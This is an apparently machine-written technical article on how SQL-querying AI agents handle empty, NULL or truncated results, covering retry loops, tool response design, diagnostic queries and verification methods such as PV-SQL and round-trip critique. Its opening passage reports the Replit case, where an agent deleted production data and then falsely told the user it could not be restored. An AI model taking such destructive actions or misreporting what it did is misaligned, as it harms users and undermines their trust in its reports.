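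People sometimes cite this as an example of what an empty result can lead to, but the only source for that explanation is the agent's own account, which it wrote later in reply to questions. A language model can produce a plausible explanation of its earlier actions without any reliable record of what caused them. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Empty results may have played a part, but nobody has established that they did.

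Whatever the cause, the case supports giving a read-only account to an agent that only answers questions, since it doesn't need permission to change data. With such an account, a bad retry can still produce a wrong answer, but it can't delete anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better ways to restore data and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

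Less dramatic changes can cause silent failures. In an early version of Beskorovainyi's tests, the models could write to the databases, and some of their queries included commands such as `ALTER TABLE ... ADD COLUMN`, which changed the schemas for later runs. A new column normally contains only NULLs, so once a model has added a column it invented, a query that uses that column can return NULL instead of causing an error. Beskorovainyi repeated the affected tests with read-only connections.

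### When nothing is the right answer

An agent that keeps rewriting its query until rows appear can report a correct empty result only by running out of attempts. *Memo-SQL* (2026) raises this objection to Alpha-SQL, which writes several queries and takes a majority vote on their results. Alpha-SQL's evaluation script discarded every empty result before counting the votes. *Memo-SQL* gives the example of a search for customers of a newly launched service who spent more than 1,000 on electronics in 2024. The correct query may well return no rows, and the script would then pick a wrong query that returns customers.

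Some systems build a similar preference into their retries. According to *MCI-SQL*, the earlier systems RSL-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL generate new queries until one returns rows or they reach a limit. When a query returns NULLs or an empty result, MCI-SQL itself instructs the model to adjust its answer "to return valid results", which a model could easily take to mean that an empty result is never valid. *SafeQL* (2026) follows convention in treating an empty result as an error, but notes that the query may be correct. *SERL-SQL* (2026) uses a more carefully worded prompt, which calls an empty result evidence that the SQL "may need to be corrected" and lets the model keep the query if its logic is sound.

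Suppose a user asks for the value of cancelled orders in the Northeast. The query uses the correct spellings, `region = 'NORTHEAST' AND status = 'CANCELLED'`, and finds no rows. Dropping the region gives 200, which is the cancelled order in the Southwest. Dropping the status gives 290, the value of all orders in the Northeast. Both numbers look like successful repairs, and both are wrong. The table does contain the value NORTHEAST and the value CANCELLED, but no row has both, so the agent should keep its empty result. (It should also mention order 6, which is in the Northeast and has no recorded status.)

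The bias does more harm when empty results are more often correct. In the counts by Shen and colleagues, every empty result on BIRD was wrong, so retrying could not spoil a correct one. On Spider, 51 were wrong and 88 were correct. If retries repaired half of the wrong queries, roughly the rate at which execution-guided decoding replaced faulty queries on WikiSQL, they would gain about 25 answers. That gain would disappear if retries also spoiled 29% of the correct ones. A benchmark like BIRD can therefore make a retry loop look better than it will be for users who often ask about things that don't exist.

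More attempts make the bias worse. If, for illustration, each needless rewrite independently has a 10% chance of returning rows that don't answer the question, a true zero has a 27% chance of turning into a wrong number after three rewrites and a 47% chance after six.

An agent should still question an empty result, but getting rows back is a poor reason to stop retrying. A better reason is that the agent has found and corrected a specific fault, or has checked the likely faults and found none. In Roig's study, on a task with several irrelevant tables, DeepSeek sometimes checked whether a total of 0 or null was real, and it returned 0 when that was correct.

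### Rules for retrying

These rules apply to results that are empty, NULL or suspicious. After an error, the message usually says what to change.

1. **Diagnose before rewriting.** Find out which condition or join removes the rows, and look up the stored values, before writing another version of the full query. If every value exists and the joins are sound, keep the result. If the column has no value that fits, as with a question about the Northwest, the agent should say so and not switch to the Northeast.

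2. **Change one thing at a time.** If an agent corrects the region to SOUTHWEST and drops the status condition in the same step, it gets 400 and may credit the new spelling. A query can also have two faults. With `region = 'SW' AND status = 'completed'`, correcting only the region still gives NULL on PostgreSQL, and an agent that judges each change by the final result might undo a correct repair. It should keep any change that the stored values support and go on to the next condition.

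3. **Never drop a condition unannounced.** The same goes for loosening one, for example by replacing `=` with a search pattern. A broader query is fine as a test. If its result ends up in the answer, the answer has to name what the figure covers, such as "400 for all regions".

4. **Keep a log.** Record each query, the reason for the change and the result. The log lets the agent see what it has already tried, and lets a developer see later how a number came about. For the Southwest question it could be as short as this:

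| Query | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completed sales, `region = 'SW'` | first attempt | NULL |
| `SELECT DISTINCT region FROM orders` | check the spelling | SOUTHWEST, NORTHEAST |
| Completed sales, `region = 'SOUTHWEST'` | use the stored spelling | 200 |

5. **Set a limit.** The systems described here allow between two repairs and six rounds. *LitE-SQL* (2025) found that the first correction brought the largest gain on BIRD, although later ones still helped. Two or three rewrites of the main query seem a sensible starting point, with a separate and larger allowance for queries that only look up values, so that the limit doesn't push the agent back to guessing. The software that runs the queries should enforce both limits, and it should also stop a query that the agent has already run on unchanged data. When the limit is reached, the agent should report what it tried and leave the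 figure open, even if one of the discarded queries returned a number.

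## Designing the query tool so that failures show

An agent that guesses at region codes could often look them up with one more query. The software between the model and the database determines whether the model receives such information and whether errors reach it in a recognizable form. Developers can change this software without changing the model.

### What common tools leave out

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, has a class called `SQLDatabase` that runs a query and turns the result into text. Going by its source code, requests to the `orders` table would produce the following:

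| Request | Text returned |
|---|---|
| `id, amount` of completed orders where `region = 'SW'` | an empty string |
| `SUM(amount)` of the same orders | `[(None,)]` |
| `COUNT(*)` of the same orders | `[(0,)]` |
| An `UPDATE` that marks order 6 as completed | an empty string |
| `amount, refund` of order 2 | `[(80, 20)]` |
| Anything from a table that doesn't exist | "Error:" and the database's message |

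An empty string can mean either that no order matched or that a command to change data succeeded. LangChain's reference page still describes this behaviour.

The error in the last row comes from a method that catches database errors and returns them as ordinary text. A model can read that text and correct its query. But a program that counts failures will record the error as a success unless it checks how the text begins.

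By default the class also leaves out column names and shortens text values longer than 300 characters, adding "..." at the end. If a model copies a shortened value into a filter, the filter will match nothing.

LangChain's class doesn't limit the number of rows, but the instructions given to the model may. LangChain's tutorial *Build a Question/Answering system over SQL data* tells the model to fetch at most five rows unless the user asks for a specific number. A request to list all orders could then return five of the six. The query would have asked for only five rows, so a tool that warns only when it cuts rows from a result would give no warning.

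Google's tool for BigQuery returns as many rows as fit into the largest permitted reply, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*. The listed output fields include column names and types, but no total row count and no sign that rows are missing. The field `jobComplete` only shows that the query has finished. A second tool fetches further rows. Google Cloud instructs the model not to call it if the first tool already returned all of them, but the model can't tell that from the documented fields.

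After an agent at Funnel kept rerunning a query that could only show a 20-row preview, Catovic recommended that tools distinguish previews from complete results and make clear how to get the next page.

### Errors that reach the model

The Model Context Protocol has two ways to report an error. A protocol error means the request itself is faulty, for example because it names an unknown tool, and the software that runs the agent may handle it without passing it to the model. A tool execution error is a result marked `isError: true`, which the software should pass to the model.

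Invalid arguments, such as a date in the wrong format, now belong in the second group. The proposal behind this rule, Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, describes how the code editor Cursor typically assumed the year 2024 when a user gave only a day and a month. Cursor then sent the same rejected request three times because the model received no explanation of why the call had failed.

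A good error message also contains what the model needs for its next attempt. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's guide for developers, a tool looks up notes by ID. When the model requests the note with ID "drafts", the tool returns `No note with id "drafts". Known ids: welcome`.

The protocol's software library converts any exception in a tool into a result with `isError: true`, unless code inside the tool has already caught it. If a developer used LangChain's error-catching method in such a tool, the model would receive "Error: no such table" in a result marked as a success.

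The protocol has no standard field for marking a result as empty or shortened, but developers can define their own in an output schema, which describes what a tool returns. The server must follow that schema, and the receiving software should check that it does. If the schema requires a field such as `truncated`, this check would catch a response that omits it.

A tool shouldn't mark an empty result as an error just because it is empty, since "nothing" may be the right answer.

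### Allowed values in the schema

A tool's schema can include an enum, a list of the values a parameter accepts, so that software can reject any other value before the request goes out. Li and colleagues examined 2,501 interface descriptions of public web services from an open directory. Of the 721,320 parameters, 7.5% had an enum and 15.2% had at least one limit that software could check, such as an enum, a number range or a required format.

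Many of the other parameters don't need a list, since nobody can enumerate every search phrase or surname. But 40.1% of the documents stated at least one limit in prose but left it out of the schema. Just 0.3% of parameters had a list of allowed values that appeared only in prose, compared with 2.4% among the services available through Monid. The Monid rate may be higher because people write those descriptions by hand, while many public ones are generated from code.

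The researchers then sent altered requests to live services from 27 vendors. They changed valid values in ways that a model might, for example from `vp` to `VP` or from "51,200" to "51-200". For each parameter, they compared the results with a valid value, with the altered value and without the filter. They scored 219 altered requests and set aside those that the service understood anyway.

| Where the limit was stated | Honest error | Silent failure |
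|---|---|---|
| In a form that software could check | 111 of 111 | 0 of 111 |
| Only in prose | 17 of 61 | 44 of 61 |

The perfect score in the first row comes almost entirely from Monid's own software, which raised 110 of the 111 errors by comparing the request with the schema. Those requests never reached the vendor. In the second row, the bad values did reach vendors, and most vendors reported success.

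Monid's error messages named the rejected parameter and listed its legal values, whereas the vendors' contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". An agent can use Monid's messages to correct its request, but with the vendors' it has to guess. The study doesn't report how often models recovered after each kind of message.

Li and colleagues also gave twelve models the same parameters with and without an enum:

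| What the description disclosed | Silent failures without an enum | Silent failures with an enum |
|---|---|---|
| One example out of 18 accepted values | 88 of 88 | 0 of 89 |
| All values written out in prose (two parameters) | 9 of 178 | 1 of 176 |

The first row is for the people-search service's department parameter, for which no model ever guessed an accepted value. This result covers only one parameter, and the questions deliberately avoided the service's own terms.

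Most of the improvement seems to come from telling the model the allowed values, since a complete list in prose worked about 95% of the time. The enum adds a check for the remaining cases. Even with enums, models sent a value outside the list in 3 of 395 calls.

Silent failures fell to zero by the study's measure, but some calls may still have returned the wrong people. The department names that the researchers recovered include `it`, `product` and `research`, but no obvious term for engineers. A model that must choose from this list can get real rows for a related department instead.

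### Filters that the tool ignores or the model weakens

Li and colleagues compared result counts to identify that the people-search service had silently dropped the company-size filter. A search with the wrongly formatted size returned exactly as many results as a search with no size filter. Matching counts are convincing only when the result is large, because a correctly applied filter can easily match every row in a small table. In the `orders` table, for example, `amount > 0` returns all six orders, as does a query with no filter. Of the 19 free-text parameters that the researchers tested separately, nine appeared to have no effect, but only two cases were conclusive, both with more than 246 million rows. The other seven had between 2 and 50 rows.

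A tool that accepts filters as separate parameters and writes the SQL itself can silently drop a filter, whereas a database applies every condition in the SQL it receives. Suppose a tool `get_sales` expects `region` and `status`, and the model sends `area = 'SOUTHWEST'` with the right status. If the tool ignores unknown names, it will return a total of 400 for both regions instead of the Southwest total. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five services through Monid, one rejected it and four ignored it. If the parameter schema sets `additionalProperties: false`, a validator will reject such names.

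Offering fewer parameters also helps. When the researchers showed models all 20 parameters of one service, two models filled in values that weren't available to them, such as a marker for the next page, in every call, while five others never did.

A semantic downgrade happens when the model replaces the user's request with a weaker one that fits the documented values. A car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, models chose `used` in all 23 calls. The service returned 21 plausible cars, and nothing in the response indicated a problem.

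Neither the tool nor a comparison of row counts can detect this, because the request is valid and the filter works. Someone has to compare the filter with the original question. In the study, completing the list of values reduced downgrades from 23 of 179 calls to none of 176.

Even a complete list of values may not include the one the user wants. If someone asks about the Northwest and the schema lists only NORTHEAST and SOUTHWEST, the tool's description should include an instruction for the model to report that no value fits.

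### From web parameters to SQL columns

All of these experiments used web interfaces, so applying their results to SQL columns is an inference. Both kinds of failure happen because the model doesn't know which spelling the system uses. But a web service receives the region as a separate parameter that software can check against an enum, whereas an SQL tool usually receives the whole query as one string. Listing the regions in the column's description tells the model which spellings are valid, but the tool can't enforce the list unless it parses the query.

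PostgreSQL can enforce the list itself. If `region` has an enum type with the values NORTHEAST and SOUTHWEST, the filter `region = 'SW'` causes an error instead of returning nothing. A `CHECK` constraint on a text column doesn't cause this error, because it restricts only the values that can be stored, not the values a query can filter on.

Some commercial products already give their agents the values stored in a column. Snowflake's *Support for sample values and enum indicators in semantic view DDL* (2026) describes a keyword, `IS_ENUM`, that marks a column's sample values as complete, so that Snowflake's agent filters only on those values. Databricks' *Tune Genie Agent quality* gives the example of a question about car sales in Florida. The agent may search for "Florida" and find nothing unless it has the stored values, which let it filter on "FL" instead.

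Showing the model a few sample rows is a weaker substitute. LangChain's schema tool shows three rows per table by default, which here would normally be orders 1 to 3. All three are in the Southwest, so they would show the spelling of that region but not that the table also contains NORTHEAST.

Some evidence from SQL suggests that better descriptions help. Microsoft's *SQL query generation from natural language* (2026) tested Databricks' Genie on poorly documented databases. Genie's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 69.23% after the team added column descriptions and instructions about the business. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used only a few dozen questions, and it didn't isolate the effect of listing values. Descriptions also don't replace the ability to look at the data. In the same project, a GPT-5 Mini agent that couldn't query the data scored 38.46%, while versions that could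 scored between 55.6% and 76.92%.

### A response for the `orders` table

When the model asks for the `id` and `amount` of completed orders with the region SW, many tools would return only `[]`. A more useful response would be:

```json
{
  "status": "no_matching_rows",
  "columns": ["id", "amount"],
  "rows": [],
  "rows_matched": 0,
  "rows_returned": 0,
  "truncated": false,
  "filters_applied": [
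    {"condition": "region = 'SW'", "rows_matched_alone": 0},
    {"condition": "status = 'COMPLETED'", "rows_matched_alone": 4}
  ],
  "known_values": {
    "region": {"values": ["NORTHEAST", "SOUTHWEST"], "complete": true}
  },
  "message": "No order has region 'SW'. This does not show that there were no sales in the Southwest."
}
```

Both responses are accurate, but only the longer one shows that the region filter removed every row and that a likely replacement exists. The model can use this information to correct the filter on its next attempt. This proposed format combines the remedies above, and its effect on agents still needs testing.

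The response includes both `rows_returned` and `rows_matched` because they can differ. If no rows match, a query for `SUM(amount)` still returns one row containing NULL, so `rows_returned` is 1 and `rows_matched` is 0. If the tool returns four of the six matching orders, `rows_returned` is 4, `rows_matched` is 6, and `truncated` is true. The tool should also set `truncated` to true when a `LIMIT` in the model's own query has left out rows. `truncated` needs to be a separate field because a query with `GROUP BY` normally returns fewer rows than it matches, even when no results are left out.

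On PostgreSQL, one query can produce all the counts:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE region = 'SW'), COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE status = 'COMPLETED'), COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE region = 'SW' AND status = 'COMPLETED') FROM orders;`

It returns 0, 4 and 0. Together, the three counts separate a wrong value from a combination that simply doesn't occur:

| Region and status in the query | Region alone | Status alone | Both | Likely explanation |
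|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW, COMPLETED | 0 | 4 | 0 | The region value is wrong |
| SOUTHWEST, completed | 3 | 0 | 0 | The status value is wrong |
| NORTHEAST, CANCELLED | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both values exist, but no order has both |

The tool needs an SQL parser to separate the conditions. This is straightforward for one table with conditions joined by `AND`, and much harder for queries with joins, subqueries or `OR`. If the tool can't separate them reliably, it should report "not checked", since a count of 0 would mislead the model.

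The tool should build the `filters_applied` list from the SQL that the database ran. If it copied the list from the model's request, it would show a filter as applied even if it had dropped that filter.

### What the extra information costs

Long tool responses take up space in the model's context, the text it can work with at once. Google's *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents*, a guide to agents that query road-traffic data, warns that returning thousands of rows slows every later turn, raises costs and distracts the model. Diagnostic fields are small by comparison, and the tool can omit most of them when a query returns the expected rows. It should always include the row counts and the `truncated` field, because a shortened result can look complete.

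Counting the matches for each filter may also be slow on a large table. The tool can skip these counts unless the result is empty or NULL, and set a time limit when it does run them.

Lists of values go out of date. In Databricks, someone has to refresh the stored values when new ones appear. If the company opened a Northwest region yesterday, an old list marked as complete could lead the agent to say that the region doesn't exist or to choose the Northeast instead. A validator using the same list would reject the correct query. For a small column such as `region`, the tool can fetch the current values when a filter fails. Stored lists should include the date they were last updated.

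A column with millions of customer names won't fit into a response. Databricks stores at most 1,024 values per column, for up to 120 columns. Ashwin_DSA, a Databricks employee, wrote on the company's forum that these are currently the most frequent values, so rare ones are missing. In *Format assistance & entity match doesn't work for me*, a post on the same forum, Jeff_Zhang reported that the agent wrote "GATE_OUT" for a stored "GATE-OUT" even though value matching was on. Another employee suggested that the column might have exceeded the limit, but one forum report isn't enough to establish the cause.

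For columns with many distinct values, the tool can search for stored values similar to the one that failed and return a few, with `complete` set to false. Snowflake's *Improve literal search to enhance Cortex Analyst responses* recommends sample values for columns with about one to ten distinct values and offers a search service for columns with more. Its example is a text filter that misses "Ice Tea" but finds "spiced tea", which is a reason to show the model the candidates before it filters on one.

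Value lists can also reveal data a user has no right to see, such as the names of patients or of customers in legal disputes. Databricks collects the representative values with the permissions of the person who set up the agent, and all of the agent's users share them. To limit the risk, it excludes tables with row filters and columns with masks, which hide sensitive values. The person who set up the agent must still switch off value matching by hand for views built on such tables.

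It is safest to run every diagnostic query under the same account and access rules as the main query. If row-level security limits the agent to the Northeast, the list of regions will then contain only NORTHEAST, and the tool must not mark it as complete. The tool can add that access rules may be hiding rows, which warns the model not to assume that missing data doesn't exist, without revealing what the rows contain.

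## Checking a result before using it

If the tool returns only rows, the agent can still get the missing information by running a few short queries. Most are counts, which usually take milliseconds on a small table. They can show why a result is empty or that a plausible-looking number is wrong.

### The procedure on the `orders` table

Suppose the agent has asked for completed sales in the Southwest with the filter `region = 'SW'` and received NULL. It can then work through five steps:

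| Step | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count all rows | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders` | 6 |
| 2. Count the rows that each filter keeps alone | the same, with `WHERE region = 'SW'` | 0 |
| | the same, with `WHERE status = 'COMPLETED'` | 4 |
| 3. List the stored regions | `SELECT region, COUNT(*) FROM orders GROUP BY region` | SOUTHWEST 3, NORTHEAST 3 |
| 4. Correct the filter | completed sales where `region = 'SOUTHWEST'` | 200 |
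| 5. Reconcile the parts with the whole | completed sales where `region = 'NORTHEAST'` | 200 |
| | completed sales with no region filter | 400 |

If step 1 had returned a count of 0, the likely cause would have been an empty copy of the table or a policy that hides every row, and changing the filters would not have helped. A nonzero count that is too low is harder to spot, because the agent needs something to compare it with, such as yesterday's count.

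Step 2 shows that the region filter is at fault. If the query has joins, the agent can add them one at a time and count the rows after each. When each filter matches some rows on its own but no row matches all of them, as with cancelled orders in the Northeast, the empty result may well be correct.

Step 3 shows the right spelling, and the counts beside each value can also reveal stray spellings. If someone had entered a seventh order under "Southwest", then "Southwest" would appear as a third region with one order.

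In step 5, the two regional figures add up to the total (200 + 200 = 400). The agent should get these figures from separate filtered queries. If it uses `GROUP BY`, every row falls into some group, so the groups always add up to the total, even when one of them has a misspelt name. Suppose the seventh order was completed and worth 60. The two filtered queries would still give 400, but the total would be 460, and the agent would find the missing order by looking into the difference.

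All three queries in step 5 use the same status filter, so they can't reveal a mistake in it. Comparing the sum of completed and cancelled orders with the total for the whole table can. The sum is 90 lower because it leaves out order 6. That order is in the Northeast, so the Southwest figure is unaffected, but completed sales in the Northeast could be 200 or 290, depending on whether order 6 was completed.

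Some figures don't add up even when they are right. Regional averages don't sum to the overall average, and regional customer counts can sum to more than the total because a customer who buys in two regions is counted in each. Totals can also change between queries if the table is being updated. Li and colleagues sent the same search twice, two calls apart, and got 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042. On PostgreSQL, running the checks in one transaction at the "repeatable read" level ensures that they all use the same data.

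### Checks on a result that looks fine

A query that returns rows can still be wrong. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote for 800 BIRD questions. Whether a query ran and returned rows predicted its correctness no better than chance. Empty results on BIRD nearly always come from wrong queries, but most wrong queries do return rows.

The share of NULLs is the easiest thing to check. `SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(status), COUNT(refund) FROM orders` returns 6, 5 and 2, so one of the six orders has no status and four have no refund. An agent about to calculate `amount - refund` would learn that the subtraction gives NULL for most of the table.

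For a join, the agent should count both the rows and the distinct orders before and after it:

| Orders | Before joining `payments` | After joining `payments` |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 rows, 6 orders | 4 rows, 3 orders |
| Completed, Southwest | 2 rows, 2 orders | 2 rows, 1 order |

If the join is only meant to add information to each order, the number of rows and the number of distinct orders should stay the same. If there are fewer distinct orders, the join has dropped some, and if there are more rows than orders, it has repeated some. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Testing Conversational Data Agents with Semantic Contract Gating* (2026) recommends checking the structure of the SQL for the same fault, and for missing filters that the business always requires, such as one that excludes test accounts.

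Software can check for repeated rows without knowing the question. *ModularSQL* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) flags a query if at least 80% of its result rows are copies of an earlier row, or if it returns an error or an empty result. On 1,532 BIRD questions, the check flagged 77 queries, 70 of them for repeated rows, and 84% of the flagged queries were wrong. Automatic repairs then raised accuracy from 65.9% to 67.8%, by a measure that counts repeated rows as a mistake. The whole procedure added an average of 120 milliseconds per query.

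However, this check would miss the faulty join in the table. Listing the completed Southwest orders after the join returns order 2 twice, so only half of the rows are copies. If the query computes the sum instead, it returns a single row, so there are no copies to detect. The check for empty results would also miss a count of 0, because the count is returned as a row.

Checking that a result falls within a plausible range catches only gross errors. Completed sales in the Southwest must be between 0 and 400, the total for all orders in the region. The correct total of 200 passes, but so do 160 and 280, the wrong totals produced by joins with `payments`. A range check is more useful for figures with natural limits, such as average age, where it would catch a result of 0.0.

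A second query is a stronger test if it calculates the figure in a different way. `SELECT SUM(paid) FROM payments` returns 400, the same as the total for completed sales in both regions, and it uses neither the region nor the status column. In a real company the two totals would rarely match exactly, since some customers pay late, but a large gap would need an explanation.

Two queries that are too similar can return the same result by luck. For the Southwest, `status = 'COMPLETED'` and `status <> 'CANCELLED'` both give 200, but the second would also count a pending order if there were one. *DPC* (2026) describes how to avoid this by building a small artificial database for each question, on which rival queries give different results. Here, a database with one pending order in the Southwest would be enough.

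### How likely an empty result is to be true

An empty result can mean that the records don't exist or that the query failed to find them. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much weight to give each explanation. Let *a* be the probability, before running the query, that the records really are absent, and *h* the probability that a faulty query hides records that exist. If a query for absent records always comes back empty, then:

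P(absent, given an empty result) = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the records are absent for 10% of questions, and that a faulty query hides the records in 5% of cases where they exist. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 concern absent records and return nothing. Of the other 900, 45 also return nothing because of a faulty query. The records are therefore absent in 100 of the 145 empty results, a probability of 0.69. If only 1% of questions concern absent records, the probability falls to 0.17.

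The last column below assumes the agent ran a check that catches four out of five faulty queries, and the check found nothing wrong. This lowers *h* from 5% to 1%.

| Records absent before the query | Probability of absence, no check | Probability of absence, after a clean check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The first row could describe a search for duplicate invoices, where finding none is normal. The Southwest question is closer to the last row, because a region that sells every day almost never has zero sales. An empty result for that question is more likely wrong than right, even if the check finds no problem. The agent should then look for causes the check couldn't detect, such as hidden rows or an out-of-date copy of the table.

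Published counts show how much the starting probability matters. Zhou and Lin applied their check to queries from their own set-up and from two older systems, one using GPT-4 and one using GPT-3.5. On BIRD, the three sets of queries returned 6, 100 and 160 empty results, all of them wrong. BIRD's questions nearly always have an answer, so *a* is close to zero. On Spider, by Shen and colleagues' counts, the data was really absent for 63% of empty results.

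A developer can estimate *a* by sampling past questions to the agent and having someone check by hand how many had no matching records. Counting how often the agent returned nothing would overestimate *a*, because that count includes empty results from faulty queries.

### The differential test

Changing one filter and watching the result can show what the filter does. Li and colleagues built SilentProbe on a comparison of three requests: one with a valid value for the filter, one with a variant of that value, and one without the filter. For each request they recorded the number of results and the identities of the first five rows. They then classified the variant:

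| What the variant returns | What it means |
|---|---|
| An error | The service openly rejected the value |
| The same as the valid value | The service understood the variant |
| Nothing, although the valid value finds rows | A silent empty result |
| The same as no filter | A silent drop |
| Anything else | The service read the value as something different |

Among completed orders, `region = 'SOUTHWEST'` returns two rows, `region = 'SW'` returns none, and leaving out the region filter returns four. The researchers already knew a valid value, but an agent usually doesn't, so it has to get one from the list of stored values. Comparing "SW" with another guess would show little if both returned no rows.

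The test can also expose a filter that SQLite doesn't interpret as intended. The condition `"order_status" <> 'CANCELLED'` uses an invented column name, and the Southwest total is 400 with or without it. The user asked for completed orders only and the region has a cancelled one, so a status filter that leaves the total unchanged must be wrong.

The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs the program on related inputs and checks that the outputs relate to one another as they should. For example, adding a filter should never add rows. Segura and colleagues applied this to web services in 2018, and Li and colleagues credit them and don't claim that the comparison itself is new. In the 2018 study, people wrote the relations for each service, 20 for Spotify and 40 for YouTube, while SilentProbe derives its tests from the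 published schemas.

Comparing results with and without a filter can't reveal whether the service applied it if the filter would make no difference to the data at hand. Li and colleagues had to exclude 42 of the 135 parameters they probed because even a valid value returned the same results as no filter. The service may have ignored some of those filters every time.

The test also misses a filter that works but has the wrong meaning, such as the one that returned ordinary used cars to a user who wanted certified pre-owned ones. And it misses any fault that affects all the requests equally. If row-level security hides the Southwest from the agent's account, every request will make it look as if the company has no such region.

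### PV-SQL: probing queries and fixed rules

Tian and Zhang automated part of this work in a system called PV-SQL. Before writing the main query, the model can run up to five small queries to examine the data, and it records what each one shows. Ordinary code then compares the main query with a checklist drawn from the wording of the question.

The checklist covers ten kinds of requirement. If the question contains "top 3", the query needs `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT`. "Unique" requires `DISTINCT` or `GROUP BY`, and "average" requires `AVG`. If a requirement is missing or the query causes an error, the model receives a description of the problem and tries again, up to five times.

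In the paper's worked example, a user wants the top three product categories by the percentage of orders from California customers "that were shipped late in 2023". One probing query shows that the database stores states as two-letter codes. A second shows the shipping and required dates, which the model uses to work out what "late" means. The first version of the SQL omits the limit of three and the year 2023, so it fails the checklist. The repaired version passes.

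The repaired query still looks wrong because it filters on the year of the order date, although the question concerns when the order shipped. It would omit an order placed in December 2022 and shipped late in January 2023. The rule only required "2023" to appear somewhere in the SQL.

With GPT-4o on BIRD, PV-SQL did better than all seven systems that Tian and Zhang compared it with. They also tested it with parts removed or replaced:

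| System | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 52.2% | 1.9 |
| Best of the other seven systems | 60.4% | 5.3 |
| PV-SQL | 65.1% | 3.4 |
| PV-SQL without probing | 62.1% | 1.0 |
| PV-SQL without checks and repairs | 61.8% | 3.1 |
| PV-SQL with a model checking instead of rules | 59.1% | 6.6 |

Probing and rule-based repair each added about three points. Letting the model check was worse than not checking at all, and took about twice as long as using the rules. The rules seldom raise false alarms, since 99.4% of the benchmark's reference queries satisfied them. Repairs fixed 91% of the violations but broke 8.7% of the requirements the query had already met, so the code has to run the whole checklist again after each repair.

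GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer model that already inspects the data unprompted would probably gain less from PV-SQL. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B, did slightly worse with PV-SQL than with a simple prompt.

For silent failures, the probing matters more than the checklist. The query with `region = 'SW'` would pass the checklist because it runs without an error and contains the right kind of sum. A developer who adopts this design should also make an empty or NULL result trigger another look.

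### Google's two verification methods

A more elaborate approach is to give the finished query to a separate checker that has not seen how the first model wrote it. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods developed at Google.

Round-Trip Critique translates the SQL back into a question. One model call receives the query and the schema, but not the user's question, and writes the question the query seems to answer. A second call compares the two questions and scores the match from 1 to 5, and the query passes with a 4 or 5. If the agent had left the region out of its query, the reverse translation would be something like "What were total completed sales?", and it would be easy to notice that the Southwest was missing.

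Synthetic Execution Consistency works like a unit test, a small test of code with a known answer. A model invents a tiny database that fits the schema and works out the right answer to the user's question on it. The method then runs the SQL on that database and rejects the query if the results differ. For example, a user asks for the total value of orders after refunds. The invented table has one order for 100 with no refund, stored as NULL, and another for 50 with a refund of 10. The right answer is 140, but the query `SELECT SUM(amount - refund) FROM orders` returns 40 and is rejected, because subtracting NULL gives NULL and `SUM` skips it.

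The researchers tested both methods with Gemini 2.5 Pro on queries for three benchmarks, including BIRD and Spider. For comparison, they ran a direct critique, which asks the model whether the SQL is correct.

| Check | Wrong queries caught | Correct queries rejected | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 22.5% | 6.2% | 8 |
| Round-Trip Critique | 34.2% | 15.8% | 41 |
| Synthetic Execution | 40.5% | 16.9% | 51 |
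| Round-trip and synthetic, both must accept | 59.8% | 30.5% | over 90 |
| All three must accept | 63.6% | 32.6% | about 100 |

The paper's headline figure, that the checks flagged 64% of a leading generator's errors, comes from the last row. Those checks also rejected about a third of the correct queries, though mistakes in the benchmarks' reference answers account for part of that figure. After examining a sample by hand, the researchers estimate that Synthetic Execution alone rejects about 4% of truly correct queries (99% confidence interval 1.8% to 8.6%) and misses about 41% of wrong ones.

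Some of the wrong queries that passed had the right general structure but looser conditions, such as an `OR` where the question needed an `AND`. Others returned the wrong columns. The researchers acknowledge that the invented databases don't reliably include awkward cases such as NULLs, although the method allows them to be added.

Neither method checks the real data, which seriously limits their use against the failures described here. If the schema lists `region` only as a text column, the reverse translation of `region = 'SW'` could well be "the Southwest", which would match the question perfectly. A model that wrote `SW` in the query may also put it in the invented table, where the query would then work. Google's test added example values to the schema, which may show the model the real spelling. The two methods are best at finding faults in logic. Counting the matching rows in the real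 table is a better way to find a value that doesn't exist.

### Trace integrity: checking the computation

An answer can be right although the computation behind it is wrong. With `status <> 'CANCELLED'` in place of `status = 'COMPLETED'`, the agent reports 200 for the Southwest, which is correct until the first pending order arrives. Dutta and Moharir call the missing quality trace integrity. The trace is the record of how the agent got its answer, and they set seven requirements for it:

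| Requirement | For the Southwest question |
|---|---|
| Explicit | The record names the measure, the filters and any joins |
| Executable | It contains the SQL, not just a description |
| Schema-valid | `orders`, `region`, `status` and `amount` all exist |
| Faithful to the operations | The query sums completed orders, not all orders that aren't cancelled |
| Replayable | Running it again on the same data gives 200 |
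| Consistent with the answer | The reply to the user also gives 200, for the Southwest |
| Auditable | A reviewer can inspect the computation and its assumptions |

Dutta and Moharir propose an execution contract, a short structured record that the agent writes before or alongside the query. It lists the tables, filters, grouping and measure that the question needs. Software can then check that the SQL has each of them and that the answer follows from the result. The agent should normally write the contract before it sees any data, so that it can't adjust its plan to fit a convenient number. Dutta and Moharir allow exceptions, such as looking up the spelling of a region, if the contract gives the reason.

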